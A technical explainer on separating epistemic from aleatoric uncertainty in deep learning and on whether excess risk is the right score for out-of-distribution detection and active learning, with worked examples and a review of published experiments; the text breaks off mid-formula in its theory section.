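# Epistemic and aleatoric uncertainty in deep learning, and whether excess risk is the right signal for out-of-distribution detection and active learning

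## What aleatoric uncertainty, epistemic uncertainty and excess risk are

Aleatoric uncertainty comes from randomness in the label itself, and epistemic uncertainty comes from the model's lack of knowledge. An image classifier may give equal probability to a 1 and a 7 because the digit is so smudged that human readers would also disagree, or because the training set had almost no digits in that handwriting. More training data would not help with the smudged digit, but it would probably let the model recognize the unfamiliar handwriting.

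Deep learning researchers distinguish epistemic from aleatoric uncertainty largely because they hope to use the epistemic part as a signal. One use is out-of-distribution (OOD) detection, which means deciding whether an input comes from a different distribution than the training data. Another is active learning, which means training in rounds and using a score to choose which unlabelled inputs people label next. From about 2018, most papers assumed that the right score for both jobs is the epistemic part, formalised as excess risk. Researchers have since used theorems and experiments to challenge that assumption, and much of the debate is about what exactly these terms measure.

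*Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (Hüllermeier and Waegeman, 2019), a survey that is the usual starting point for the vocabulary, compares a coin flip with the question of whether the Swahili word "kichwa" means head or tail. A person who speaks no Swahili may be equally unsure about both. A dictionary would settle the word's meaning, but no reference book would help predict the coin flip. The survey also borrows an example from weather forecasting, in which a forecaster can be very sure that the chance of rain is 50%, or can give 20% as a best guess based on hardly any data.

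### A fair coin and a coin of unknown bias

A forecaster with no reason to favour either side will give heads a probability of 1/2 on the next toss, both for a fair coin and for a coin whose bias nobody has measured. *Using Sets of Probability Measures to Represent Uncertainty* (Halpern, 2018) opens with this pair to show what the shared probability leaves out. If heads has probability 1/2 and the tosses are independent, a million tosses will give between 498,000 and 502,000 heads with probability above 0.999. That forecast is sound for the fair coin but absurd for the unmeasured one, because the forecaster has no idea of its bias.

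Past tosses don't change the forecast for the fair coin. For the unmeasured coin, a forecaster who starts by treating every bias from 0 to 1 as equally likely should raise the probability of heads to 2/3 after a single head. According to the textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021), the error in estimates of the bias can shrink no faster than 1/√n, where n is the number of tosses. For a nearly fair coin, that means a standard error of about 0.05 after 100 tosses and 0.005 after 10,000. Epistemic uncertainty is the part that more tosses reduce, and aleatoric uncertainty is the uncertainty about the next toss that would remain even if the bias were known exactly.

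Whether uncertainty is reducible, and therefore epistemic, depends on what is allowed to change. Hüllermeier and Waegeman give the example of two classes that overlap when the data record one feature and separate cleanly when the data record two. With one feature the overlap is aleatoric, because more examples cannot resolve it, although measuring the second feature would. Gillis and Trappenberg (2026), in *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning*, call the split a modelling convention, since the same variability can fall on either side depending on the model class and the features. In the definitions below, the inputs and the set of labels are therefore fixed, and only the predictor can improve.

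### Total risk, Bayes risk and excess risk at one input

Fix a single input, say one image. Write p for the true probabilities of its labels and q for the probabilities that a model predicts. A loss ℓ(q, y) is the penalty on the prediction q when the label turns out to be y. The total risk is the expected loss of that prediction at that input:

total risk = Σ p(y) ℓ(q, y), summed over the labels y.

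The Bayes risk is the expected loss, at the same input, of the best possible predictor. It is above zero whenever the label is random, and it does not depend on the model, which is why it serves as the usual formal measure of aleatoric uncertainty. The excess risk is what remains:

excess risk = total risk − Bayes risk.

*DEUP* (Lahlou, Jain and colleagues, 2021) argued that this gap is a sound measure of epistemic uncertainty. Some papers, including *Evaluating Epistemic Uncertainty* (Paplhám, Waegeman and colleagues, 2026), call it regret. The gap is defined at one input because risk averaged over all inputs, the usual quantity in learning theory, cannot rank one image above another.

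For example, suppose a regression target has true mean μ and noise variance σ² at some input, and the model predicts f. With squared-error loss, Lahlou and colleagues derive a total risk of σ² + (f − μ)². The noise variance σ² is the Bayes risk, and (f − μ)², the squared distance between the prediction and the true mean, is the excess risk.

A trained network can perform worse than the best possible predictor for more than one reason, and excess risk measures the total shortfall. The network may be unable to represent the best predictor, which Hüllermeier and Waegeman call model uncertainty. There may also be too little training data to find the best function that the network can represent, which they call approximation uncertainty. They class both as epistemic. Common estimates of excess risk capture approximation uncertainty much better than model uncertainty.

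### The Bregman form

Most classifiers are trained with a proper scoring rule, which is a loss for probability forecasts that is lowest in expectation when the forecaster reports the true probabilities. The rule is strictly proper if every other report has a higher expected loss. The log loss, −ln q(y), is strictly proper, and so is the Brier score, the squared distance between the vector q and a vector with a 1 at the correct label and 0 elsewhere. *Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles* (Lakshminarayanan, Pritzel and Blundell, 2016) points out that the ordinary cross-entropy loss for neural classifiers is the log loss.

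Under any strictly proper scoring rule the best possible prediction is p itself, and the excess risk takes a particular geometric form, a Bregman divergence. The reason is short. Let G(p) be the Bayes risk with its sign reversed, as a function of the true probabilities. For a fixed prediction q, the total risk with its sign reversed is a straight-line function of p, since it only averages fixed losses with weights p. That line meets G at p = q, where the prediction is exactly right. Everywhere else it lies below G, because a wrong prediction costs more than the right one. So G is a convex bowl and the line is its tangent at q. The excess risk is the height of the bowl above the tangent at the point p:

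excess risk = G(p) − G(q) − ⟨∇G(q), p − q⟩.

The angle brackets denote the scalar product, and the right-hand side is the definition of the Bregman divergence generated by G. *Predictive Uncertainty Quantification via Risk Decompositions for Strictly Proper Scoring Rules* (Kotelevskii and Panov, 2024) derives the formula and works it out for several losses. *Subjective Risk Decomposition* (Alamri, Caprio and Brown, 2026) traces the representation behind it to the statistician Leonard Savage in 1971.

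For the Brier score, G(p) is Σ p(y)² − 1, and the formula gives Σ p(y)² − Σ q(y)² − 2 Σ q(y)(p(y) − q(y)). This simplifies to Σ (p(y) − q(y))², the squared distance between the two probability vectors. For the log loss, G(p) is Σ p(y) ln p(y), the negative of the entropy, and the formula gives Σ p(y) ln(p(y)/q(y)), the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence from the truth to the prediction.

For example, suppose the true probabilities of two labels are (0.7, 0.3) and the model predicts (0.9, 0.1), so it favors the more likely label but is overconfident. Under log loss, measured in nats (natural-log units), the total risk is −0.7 ln 0.9 − 0.3 ln 0.1 = 0.765. The Bayes risk is the entropy of the true probabilities, −0.7 ln 0.7 − 0.3 ln 0.3 = 0.611. The excess risk is the difference, 0.154. About four fifths of the expected loss comes from randomness in the label, which no improvement to the model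 would remove.

| Loss | Total risk | Bayes risk | Excess risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log loss (nats) | 0.765 | 0.611 | 0.154 |
| Brier score | 0.50 | 0.42 | 0.08 |
| Zero-one loss | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0 |

Under the zero-one loss, which only counts wrong answers, the excess risk here is zero, because the model picks the more probable label, as the best possible predictor would. This loss is proper but not strictly proper, so many different predictions are equally good under it. Excess risk also differs between strictly proper losses. If the model had predicted (0.5, 0.5), it would have been equally far from the true probabilities, but underconfident instead of overconfident. The Brier excess risk would still be 0.08, but the excess risk under log loss would fall from 0.154 to 0.082, because log loss penalizes overconfidence more heavily. The excess risk of a prediction therefore depends on the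 choice of loss, which in deep learning is nearly always the log loss.

### Estimating the risks without the true probabilities

These calculations used p, which is unknown in practice. An ordinary training set has only one label per image, which is not enough to tell whether the true probabilities were (0.7, 0.3) or (0.99, 0.01). Researchers therefore estimate the risks, usually by using a collection of plausible models in place of p.

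In Bayesian statistics that collection is the posterior, the probability distribution over model parameters given the training data. Each setting of the parameters gives a prediction, and the model's final forecast is the average of those predictions, weighted by the posterior. If many settings remain plausible, their predictions can differ. The exact posterior is infeasible to compute for a neural network with millions of weights, so every practical method approximates it.

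The deep ensemble, a set of networks trained separately on the same task, is the approximation with the best reputation. Lakshminarayanan and colleagues started each network from different random weights, trained each on the whole training set in a different random order, and averaged the predicted probabilities. They recommended five networks. They also tried the classical way to make an ensemble diverse, giving each network its own random resample of the data, and found that it made the results worse. They presented the method as an alternative to Bayesian neural networks, but later authors commonly treat the members as rough samples from a posterior. Gillis and Trappenberg still consider deep ensembles the gold standard of the field. The computation required keeps ensembles small, though. Wimmer, Sale and colleagues (2022), in *Quantifying Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine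 Learning*, note that ensembles typically have five to ten members and so sample the range of plausible predictions coarsely.

With such a collection in hand, the standard calculation splits an entropy. Write qᵢ for the prediction of member i, q̄ for the average prediction, and H for the entropy, which is largest when all labels are equally probable and zero when one label is certain. Then:

H(q̄) = average of H(qᵢ) + mutual information.

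The left side is the total uncertainty of the averaged prediction. The average entropy of the members estimates the aleatoric part, since only randomness in the label remains once the parameters are fixed. The mutual information is the remainder, and it is the most widely used epistemic score. Depeweg, Hernández-Lobato and colleagues (2018) interpret the terms this way in *Decomposition of Uncertainty in Bayesian Deep Learning for Efficient and Risk-sensitive Learning*. They also decompose the variance, with the variance of the members' mean predictions as the epistemic part.

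What has a difference between two entropies to do with excess risk? Suppose that the model reports q̄, and that the truth happens to be the prediction qᵢ of one member. By the result above, the excess risk under log loss is then the KL divergence from qᵢ to q̄:

Σ qᵢ(y) ln qᵢ(y) − Σ qᵢ(y) ln q̄(y).

We don't know which member is right, so we average this expression over the posterior. The left-hand sum becomes minus the average entropy of the members. In the right-hand sum, ln q̄(y) is the same for every member, so averaging only replaces qᵢ(y) with q̄(y), and the term becomes H(q̄). The result, H(q̄) minus the average of H(qᵢ), is the mutual information. Under log loss, mutual information is therefore the excess risk a Bayesian forecaster should expect given the posterior. Xu and Raginsky (2020), in *Minimum Excess Risk in Bayesian Learning*, proved the corresponding identity for risks averaged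 over inputs and training sets. Under squared loss, the same reasoning gives the posterior variance of the predicted mean, as Paplhám and colleagues explain.

In the coin example, if one member of a two-member ensemble predicts (0.9, 0.1) and the other (0.1, 0.9), their average is (0.5, 0.5), with entropy 0.693. Each member's prediction has entropy 0.325, so the mutual information is the difference, 0.368. If both members predict (0.5, 0.5), the average and its entropy are the same, but the mutual information is 0. Anyone who saw only the averaged prediction could not tell these ensembles apart. The table adds the coin for which every bias is equally likely and a coin that has either two heads or two tails.

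| Belief about the probability of heads | Entropy of the average | Average entropy | Mutual information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both members say 0.5 | 0.693 | 0.693 | 0 |
| One member says 0.9, the other 0.1 | 0.693 | 0.325 | 0.368 |
| Every value from 0 to 1 equally likely | 0.693 | 0.500 | 0.193 |
| Either 0 or 1, equally likely | 0.693 | 0 | 0.693 |

The coin the forecaster knows nothing about gets a lower epistemic score than the coin with two identical faces. Wimmer and colleagues count this against mutual information as a measure of ignorance. But mutual information is correct as a measure of expected excess risk, since a forecast of 1/2 is much further off for a two-headed coin than for most coins.

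The expected excess risk can differ widely from the actual one, as two-member ensembles show. If the members predict 0.9 and 0.1 for a fair coin, the averaged prediction is exactly right and its excess risk is 0, but the mutual information is 0.368. If both members predict 0.5 for a coin that lands heads nine times in ten, the mutual information is 0 and the excess risk is 0.368. Mutual information underestimates excess risk in this way when all the members share a mistake, and Lahlou and colleagues stress that shared mistakes are to be expected when the model family does not contain the truth. As an illustration, they fitted a Gaussian process, a standard Bayesian regression model, to points at the two ends of an interval. In the gap between them, the model's error band failed badly to enclose the true curve. The spread of a posterior covers only the functions that the model family, its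 prior and the training procedure make available.

The log loss does not determine a unique estimate of excess risk either. Kotelevskii and Panov observe that the formula for excess risk compares the truth with a prediction, and that either the individual members or their average can stand in for each. Mutual information uses the members as the truth and the average as the prediction, which gives 0.368 for the ensemble that predicts 0.9 and 0.1. Using the members for both and averaging over all pairs gives 0.879. Using the average for both gives 0 for every ensemble, so it is useless as a score.

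### Out-of-distribution detection

A classifier normally assigns every input to one of its known classes. *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a food classifier that receives a selfie and should reject it instead of naming a dish. An OOD detector scores each input and flags it if the score passes a threshold.

An input can differ from the training data through semantic shift, meaning it comes from a class the model was never trained on, like the selfie. It can also differ through covariate shift, where it looks different but keeps its label. *Handling Out-of-Distribution Data* (2025) formally defines covariate shift as a change in the distribution of the inputs that leaves the probability of each label, given the input, unchanged. *Dissecting Out-of-Distribution Detection and Open-Set Recognition* (2024) illustrates both shifts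 with a system on the road. A bicycle is a semantic shift if the model has no bicycle category. Night-time is a covariate shift because the categories are still familiar, though the system may well perform worse.

The difference matters for excess risk, which is defined only if the input has true label probabilities. A photograph of a dog at night still has them. Kotelevskii and Panov ask what these probabilities would be for a photograph of a pigeon given to a model that only distinguishes cats from dogs. No pair of probabilities for "cat" and "dog" is correct there, and they describe the true distribution at such an input as vague. A network will still output a pair of probabilities for the pigeon, and an ensemble will still produce a mutual information, but it is unclear what that mutual information estimates.

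Researchers usually judge an OOD detector by its AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. This curve plots the share of OOD inputs that the detector flags against the share of in-distribution inputs that it flags by mistake, over all thresholds. The area equals the probability that a random OOD input scores higher than a random in-distribution one. Suppose three in-distribution images score 0.1, 0.2 and 0.4, and two OOD images score 0.3 and 0.5. The OOD image scores higher in five of the six pairs, so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83. A score that carries no information has an AUROC of 0.5, and a perfect one has an AUROC of 1. AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so a badly scaled estimate of excess risk can still have an excellent AUROC.

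### Active learning

Labels are often the expensive part of a dataset. In active learning, the model starts with a small labelled set and a large pool of unlabelled inputs. An acquisition score ranks the pool, people label the top-ranked inputs, the model trains again on the enlarged set, and the cycle repeats until the labelling budget runs out. *Bayesian Active Learning for Classification and Preference Learning* (Houlsby, Huszár and colleagues, 2011) describes the goal as getting the best model from the least data.

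Their own acquisition score, Bayesian Active Learning by Disagreement (BALD), is the mutual information between the label and the parameters. It is highest where the averaged prediction is uncertain but individual settings of the parameters give confident, conflicting predictions. They derived it without using excess risk, by looking for the label expected to most reduce uncertainty about the parameters. Because mutual information is symmetric, this expected reduction equals the expected reduction in uncertainty about the label from knowing the parameters. BALD therefore ranks a smudged digit low if every setting of the parameters puts it at 50–50, since labeling it again would do little to reduce uncertainty about the parameters.

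To benchmark an acquisition score, researchers measure the retrained model's accuracy on test data after each round and compare it with the accuracy achieved using other scores and the same number of labels. The usual baseline is random choice from the pool. Test accuracy describes the retrained model over the whole test set, whereas excess risk describes the current model at a single input.

### The assumption in dispute

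The assumption is that excess risk at an input, or an estimate of it such as mutual information, is the best score for ranking inputs in both OOD detection and active learning. "Best" means better than the other scores available for the same model, especially the entropy of the averaged prediction, which measures total uncertainty, and the average entropy of the members' predictions, which measures the aleatoric part. The best score is the one that has the highest AUROC in OOD detection, or that leads to the most accurate model for a given number of labels in active learning. Kotelevskii and Panov give a version of the reasoning behind this assumption before their experiments. They write that the uncertainty in OOD detection is epistemic, so they expect excess risk and total risk to do well and Bayes risk to fail.

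A much weaker claim is that the score beats chance, meaning an AUROC above 0.5 for OOD detection, or better models than labelling randomly chosen examples produces for active learning. Hardly anyone disputes this for OOD detection, since any score that tends to be somewhat higher on OOD images will satisfy it. Suppose mutual information reaches an AUROC of 0.85 on some benchmark, which establishes the weak claim there. If the entropy of the same ensemble's averaged prediction reaches 0.90, the strong claim is false on that benchmark.

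The strong claim can also fail for two reasons, which call for different remedies. Excess risk may rank the inputs well while mutual information estimates it poorly, in which case better ensembles or posteriors would help. Or the true excess risk may rank the inputs wrongly for the task, in which case even a perfect estimate would rank them wrongly.

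## How epistemic uncertainty became the standard score, and the evidence its advocates gave

*What Uncertainties Do We Need in Bayesian Deep Learning for Computer Vision?* (Kendall and Gal, 2017) gave the best-known version of the claim that epistemic uncertainty can identify inputs unlike the training data and that aleatoric uncertainty alone cannot. Kendall and Gal were concerned with safety, and discussed a fatal crash in May 2016 in which an assisted-driving system mistook the white side of a trailer for bright sky. They thought the system would probably have avoided the crash if it had been able to assign high uncertainty to that prediction.

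### Kendall and Gal's test on unfamiliar scenes

Their networks estimated aleatoric uncertainty by predicting the amount of noise at each pixel alongside the main output. They estimated epistemic uncertainty separately, using Monte Carlo dropout. Dropout switches off random units of a network during training. Monte Carlo dropout keeps doing so after training, runs the same image through the network many times (50 here) and treats the varying outputs as samples from the posterior.

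Kendall and Gal then tested each network on new images from its training dataset and on NYUv2, an unrelated set of indoor scenes. The tasks were to estimate the depth of every pixel and, for networks trained on street scenes, to label every pixel. The table gives the average uncertainties over all pixels. The units differ between columns and between tasks, so only the change from familiar to unfamiliar scenes is meaningful.

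| Task | Test scenes | Aleatoric score | Epistemic score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Depth | Familiar | 0.485 | 2.78 |
| Depth | Unfamiliar | 0.461 | 4.87 |
| Labelling | Familiar | 0.111 | 1.36 |
| Labelling | Unfamiliar | 0.264 | 11.8 |

The depth results fit Kendall and Gal's claim, made about both tasks, that aleatoric uncertainty does not increase on unfamiliar data. In the labelling task, however, the aleatoric score more than doubled. The epistemic score rose almost ninefold, but a larger rise in the average does not by itself make a score a better detector. If every street scene had an aleatoric score of 0.111 and every indoor scene 0.264, that score would separate them perfectly. Kendall and Gal did not report an AUROC, so their experiment shows that epistemic uncertainty rises on unfamiliar scenes but not which score detects them better.

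They also found that the two estimates overlap in practice. When they discarded the most uncertain pixels, precision improved in nearly the same way whichever kind of uncertainty they had modelled. They suggested that when a network has only one of the two estimates, that estimate compensates for the missing one.

Kendall and Gal defined epistemic uncertainty as uncertainty that enough data can explain away. *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* (Young, 2026) calls this the most cited definition in the field. The definition fits OOD inputs badly, because a network may learn little about kitchens from any number of street scenes. Kendall and Gal noted this exception themselves. Young makes the problem exact with an example that has two types of input, A and B. Type A labels are fair coin flips, while a single hidden bit determines the label of every type B input. Any amount of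 type A data carries no information about the bit, so after training on type A alone, the mutual information at a type B input stays at ln 2, the maximum for two labels. One type B label would reduce it to zero.

All the uncertainty about type B is epistemic when measured by mutual information, but none of it is epistemic by the usual definition, because more training data of the same kind never reduces it. This is evidence against the definition, not the detector, since mutual information is high on exactly the unfamiliar inputs here. It also shows that researchers had been using "epistemic uncertainty" to mean two different things.

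### The argument in premises

Depeweg and colleagues applied their decompositions to reinforcement learning and active learning, but not to OOD detection. In active learning, mutual information did at least as well as total entropy on three toy problems. In one toy problem, mutual information was high exactly where data were scarce, but they warned that this might not hold in more complicated settings. It did not hold in a simulated two-dimensional system, where the epistemic estimate was highest in the top right corner even though data were scarcest in the bottom right. This was because the system's behaviour was harder to learn at the top.

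The clearest early statement of the case for detection came from Smith and Gal (2018), in *Understanding Measures of Uncertainty for Adversarial Example Detection*. An adversarial example is an image that someone has altered slightly so that a network misclassifies it with confidence. Smith and Gal worked from the hypothesis that such images lie away from natural images, in regions where the network extrapolates freely. Their reasoning has three premises:

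1. The training data constrain a model less at inputs far from them.
2. Epistemic uncertainty, measured by mutual information, is high where the data constrain the model little and low where they constrain it well.
3. Aleatoric uncertainty is high on some inputs close to the training data, such as a digit that could be either a 1 or a 7.

The entropy of the averaged prediction includes both kinds of uncertainty, so it should be high on both unfamiliar and ambiguous inputs, while mutual information should be high only on unfamiliar ones. A detector based on entropy would therefore raise false alarms on familiar but ambiguous inputs, which a detector based on mutual information would avoid.

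Some familiar inputs are ambiguous, but how much they hurt entropy's performance at OOD detection depends on how many there are. If 2% of the familiar images are so ambiguous that their entropy exceeds that of every OOD image, they lower entropy's AUROC by at most 0.02. Smith and Gal suspected that earlier researchers had not run into the problem because their test sets contained too few ambiguous inputs.

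Whether a model is uncertain far from its data depends on the functions it can represent. Hüllermeier and Waegeman illustrate this with two classes of points. If a learner can draw only straight boundaries, all the boundaries that fit the data can agree on a new point's class, but if it can also draw curves, some of them will disagree. With a very flexible learner, a point in an empty region could belong to either class, which is what the first two premises assume. Neural networks are this flexible, though training may reach only some of the functions that fit the data.

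The argument also rests on the unstated premise that the aleatoric estimate carries no useful signal about unfamiliarity. If that estimate also tends to rise on OOD inputs, as it did in Kendall and Gal's labelling task, then total entropy combines two useful signals, and the gain could outweigh the false alarms on ambiguous images. Only an experiment can show which effect is larger.

Hüllermeier and Waegeman made the argument more general. They attributed aleatoric uncertainty to "conflict", where examples of several classes overlap, and epistemic uncertainty to "ignorance", where there are few examples of any class. But they had in mind sparse regions of a fixed distribution, and they were more cautious about changes to the distribution itself. For example, a confidence interval for a coin's bias is no longer justified if someone may swap the coin between tosses, or if a new rule makes some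 tosses invalid. They wrote that such changes make even assessing the uncertainty difficult, if not impossible, and they treated OOD inputs as a problem with only first proposals for solving it.

Applied work based practical advice on this argument. In *Detecting and Mitigating Test-time Failure Risks via Model-agnostic Uncertainty Learning*, Lahoti, Gummadi and Weikum (2021) built a tool that attaches to any trained classifier and flags likely errors. It recommends abstaining when the aleatoric score is high and collecting more data of that kind when the epistemic score is high. Their example of high epistemic uncertainty is a garment that a network misclassified with 0.94 confidence, although the training set had hardly any similar images. The tool trains an ensemble of decision trees to predict the classifier's errors and computes the epistemic score from that ensemble. Relying again on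 the first premise, they expected the ensemble to be uncertain far from the training data because the trees had no training examples there either.

### Smith and Gal's experiments

Smith and Gal directly tested the difference between ambiguous and unfamiliar images by blending digits of different classes from MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits. Averaging the pixels of two digits gives something like a double exposure, which does not look like any digit. They also used an autoencoder, a network that compresses an image into a few numbers and reconstructs the image from them. Averaging the numbers for two digits and reconstructing an image from the result gives a plausible digit between the two classes.

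Entropy was high for both kinds of halfway image. Mutual information peaked clearly for the pixel averages and stayed roughly flat for the plausible digits. Smith and Gal found the same pattern across 3,000 random test digits. This is good evidence for the premises, because both scores came from the same network and only the kind of image changed. It depends on the assumption, which they state, that the autoencoder's images stay close to real digits. Pixel averages are also an unusual kind of unfamiliar input.

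Their second experiment used photographs of cats and dogs. They retrained the last layers of a large image network with dropout, ran each image through it 20 times, and tried to tell adversarial images from ordinary and noisy ones. The table gives the AUROC at the weaker of two attack strengths.

| Attack | Entropy | Mutual information |
|---|---|---|
| Basic iterative | 0.07 | 0.73 |
| Momentum iterative | 0.05 | 0.66 |
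| Fast gradient | 0.43 | 0.56 |

Smith and Gal concluded that only mutual information was useful, but entropy also separated adversarial images from ordinary ones. Its AUROC of 0.07 means that adversarial images nearly always had lower entropy, so a detector that flagged low entropy would have scored 0.93. Reversing the entropy score would have beaten mutual information against all three attacks. Smith and Gal explain that an attack lowers entropy as a side effect of raising the probability of a wrong class. A reversed detector would be unsuitable for ordinary OOD inputs, where entropy tends to rise. The large gap in the table is therefore partly due to how the attacks work, and it gives little indication of how the scores compare on non-adversarial inputs.

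Smith and Gal also reported cases that go against the second premise. They mapped the scores over the autoencoder's space of possible digits and found large regions, far from any training data, with high entropy and low mutual information. In some places the network confidently classified nonsense images, including one it labeled as a 2. Smith and Gal blamed dropout, which explores the posterior only near one solution. A small ensemble of dropout networks corrected the scores in some of these regions, though they noted that such an ensemble isn't guaranteed to capture the true posterior.

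### Ambiguous digits and feature density

Mukhoti and colleagues (2023) made the most elaborate case that a prediction can have high entropy because the image is ambiguous rather than unfamiliar. Their method, Deep Deterministic Uncertainty (DDU), needs only one network, which turns each image into a list of numbers, called features, from which the last layer predicts the class. After training, DDU fits a Gaussian distribution to the features of each class. A new image counts as unfamiliar if its features have low density under all of these Gaussians. If the density is high, the entropy of the network's prediction (the softmax entropy) indicates whether the image is ambiguous.

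To show why both scores are necessary, they created a set of ambiguous digits. They mixed the codes of two MNIST digits in an autoencoder, as Smith and Gal had done, and drew labels for each resulting image from the predictions of an ensemble. They then trained new networks on 60,000 ambiguous and 60,000 ordinary digits. Softmax entropy was high on the ambiguous digits, so it could not separate them from unfamiliar images. Feature density could separate them, provided that the network's architecture prevented it from mapping different images to the same features.

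They selected the ambiguous digits by filtering out junk images with an ensemble's mutual information, then choosing from the rest to cover a wide range of entropies. The selected images therefore had high entropy and low mutual information partly by design. Half of the familiar data were also ambiguous, surely far more than in most image datasets, so the experiment shows that entropy can fail in the predicted way, but not how often it does.

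On ordinary benchmarks the advantage was smaller. The next table gives the AUROC for a large network trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. The OOD images came from SVHN (house numbers), CIFAR-100 (photographs of other classes) and Tiny ImageNet.

| Model and score | SVHN | CIFAR-100 | Tiny ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| One network, softmax entropy | 0.941 | 0.900 | 0.891 |
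| One network, feature density | 0.979 | 0.913 | 0.911 |
| Ensemble, entropy of the average | 0.977 | 0.921 | 0.901 |
| Ensemble, mutual information | 0.972 | 0.913 | 0.909 |

Feature density beat the softmax entropy of the same network on all three datasets and roughly matched an ensemble that takes several times as much compute to train, which is a real practical gain. But an input can have low density and excess risk close to zero. For example, a photograph of an oddly coloured dog may have features unlike those of any training image, and the network may still classify it correctly and with the right confidence. DDU assumes the first premise when it treats low density as epistemic uncertainty, so its success cannot confirm that premise.

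### Predicting the error directly

Lahlou and colleagues argued for excess risk by name. Their method, Direct Epistemic Uncertainty Prediction (DEUP), tries to estimate it without relying on disagreement between models. With a fixed training set it works as follows:

1. Train the main model as usual and keep a validation set that it never sees.
2. Record the main model's loss on every validation example.
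3. Train a second model, the error predictor, to predict that loss from the input, using squared error.
4. For a new input, take the predicted loss and subtract an estimate of the aleatoric uncertainty there.

The error predictor learns the total risk, because the best prediction of a random quantity under squared error is its mean. In the earlier example, with true probabilities (0.7, 0.3) and a prediction of (0.9, 0.1), the log loss is 0.105 seven times in ten and 2.303 three times in ten. A good error predictor would output the average, 0.765, and subtracting the Bayes risk would leave the excess risk of 0.154. Unlike mutual information, this procedure can detect a mistake that every member of an ensemble shares, because the mistake shows up in the validation losses.

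The difficult step is estimating the aleatoric part to subtract. If the labels contain no noise, it is zero. If an experimenter can measure the outcome several times at the same input, as biologists often do, the variance of those measurements estimates it for squared loss. When neither applies, Lahlou and colleagues recommend subtracting nothing, which gives an upper bound on the epistemic uncertainty. They argue that this does little harm when the scores are used only to rank inputs and the aleatoric part varies little between them.

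They followed that advice in their OOD experiment, noting that measuring the disagreement between human labellers would require a separate study. They trained a network on CIFAR-10 and used SVHN's house numbers as the OOD data. The main model made a separate yes-or-no prediction for each class, and the correct output for a house number was "no" for all ten, so the loss was defined even on images that belonged to none of the classes. To get examples of errors on unfamiliar images for the error predictor, they repeatedly left some classes out of training and recorded the errors on those classes. The error predictor's inputs included a density estimate and the variance from another uncertainty method.

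They measured the rank correlation between predicted uncertainty and actual loss on SVHN images, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. DEUP reached 0.426, against 0.381 for a deep ensemble, so it was better at ranking the images by loss. It was no better at detecting OOD images, where both methods had an AUROC of 0.933. These results come from one pair of datasets and three training runs.

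Lahlou and colleagues did not subtract aleatoric uncertainty, so their score estimated total risk. This choice is defensible for CIFAR-10, where most labels are clear, and for SVHN, where the convention removes all randomness from the label. But when aleatoric uncertainty is close to zero, total risk and excess risk are nearly equal, so the experiment cannot support the strong claim that excess risk is the better score.

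### What a winning score can establish

A paper that introduces a method can show that its score beats older ones on a benchmark, but it is much harder to show that the score wins because it is epistemic, since new methods usually change several things at once. DEUP's error predictor, for instance, was trained on left-out classes, and an ordinary ensemble gets no such training.

DDU's own results show that such details can determine whether an epistemic score beats softmax entropy. Its standard version fits a Gaussian to each class with its own covariance matrix, which describes how widely and in what directions the features of that class spread. When Mukhoti and colleagues used one shared matrix for all classes instead, the AUROC for CIFAR-10 against CIFAR-100 fell from 0.913 to 0.829, well below the 0.900 of softmax entropy. Against SVHN it rose slightly, from 0.979 to 0.984. Both versions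 score the density of the same kind of features, and both would count as epistemic.

A fairer test of the claim keeps the model fixed and changes only the part of its uncertainty used as the score, as when an ensemble's mutual information is compared with the entropy of its averaged prediction. For several years hardly anyone made this comparison. Mukhoti and colleagues listed ten papers on OOD detection and found only two that had tried ensemble mutual information as a score, *Predictive Uncertainty Estimation via Prior Networks* and *Ensemble Distribution Distillation*. The prior-networks paper argued that OOD inputs call for a third kind of uncertainty. Most of the other papers used the confidence of a single network. The list was not a full review, but it suggests that the claim had spread largely without direct tests.

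Mukhoti and colleagues thought the gap showed that other researchers had overlooked the confusion between ambiguous and unfamiliar images. They ran the missing comparison themselves, with five network architectures and five pairs of familiar and OOD datasets, but mutual information had the higher average AUROC in only 10 of the 25 cases. Many of the differences were tiny, and on CIFAR-100 it was higher in six of ten cases. This is still weak support for a score that is supposed to be better in principle, and later comparisons have been less favourable.

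Even consistently better results would leave a problem that Hüllermeier and Waegeman pointed out in their survey. Datasets normally contain no true value of the uncertainty, so researchers judge an uncertainty estimate by how useful it is, for example in deciding when a classifier should abstain. But the same success at OOD detection cannot show both that a score measures epistemic uncertainty and that epistemic uncertainty detects OOD inputs. Separating the two claims requires knowing the excess risk independently of the detection result.

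## Theory: would a perfectly known excess risk detect unfamiliar inputs?

In a theoretical argument, we can assume that the excess risk at every input is known, which we can't do in experiments on ordinary data. If excess risk is the right signal for OOD detection, a detector that uses its exact values should be hard to beat.

### The best possible detector

An OOD detector has to decide whether an input came from the in-distribution density, p_in(x), or from the OOD density, p_out(x). Suppose it pays a cost of a times the share of in-distribution inputs it flags, plus b times the share of OOD inputs it misses. Flagging a small region around x adds a cost proportional to a·p_in(x) and saves a cost proportional to b·p_out(x). The cheapest detector therefore flags x exactly when

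p_out(x) / p_in(x) > a / b.

Changing how much misses and false alarms count moves the threshold but doesn't change the order of the inputs. If another detector caught more OOD inputs at the same false-alarm rate, its weighted error would be lower than that of the density ratio, which is impossible because the density ratio already minimizes it. The density ratio therefore catches the most OOD inputs at every false-alarm rate, so no score can have a higher AUROC. This is the Neyman–Pearson lemma (1933). Paplhám and colleagues apply it to OOD detection and note that the ratio depends on neither the labels nor the loss.

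Excess risk depends on both the classification task and the loss. Suppose two classifiers learn from the same photographs, one to separate cats from dogs and the other to separate indoor from outdoor scenes. The ideal OOD detector is the same for both, but their excess risks will generally rank the images differently. *Uncertainty Quantification for Machine Learning* (2025) compared epistemic scores derived from three losses. Mutual information, which is the score for log loss, best separated familiar from unfamiliar images. The score for zero-one loss is a weaker signal because it is zero whenever the predicted classes agree.

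Excess risk could still be an ideal detector if it happened to put the inputs in the same order as the density ratio. Something close to this holds for the Nadaraya–Watson estimator, a classical method that averages the training labels and gives the most weight to nearby points. *Nonparametric Uncertainty Quantification for Single Deterministic Neural Network* (2022) uses a known result about its error. With two classes and a large number N of training points, the variance of the error at x is proportional to

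σ²(x) / (N p_in(x)),

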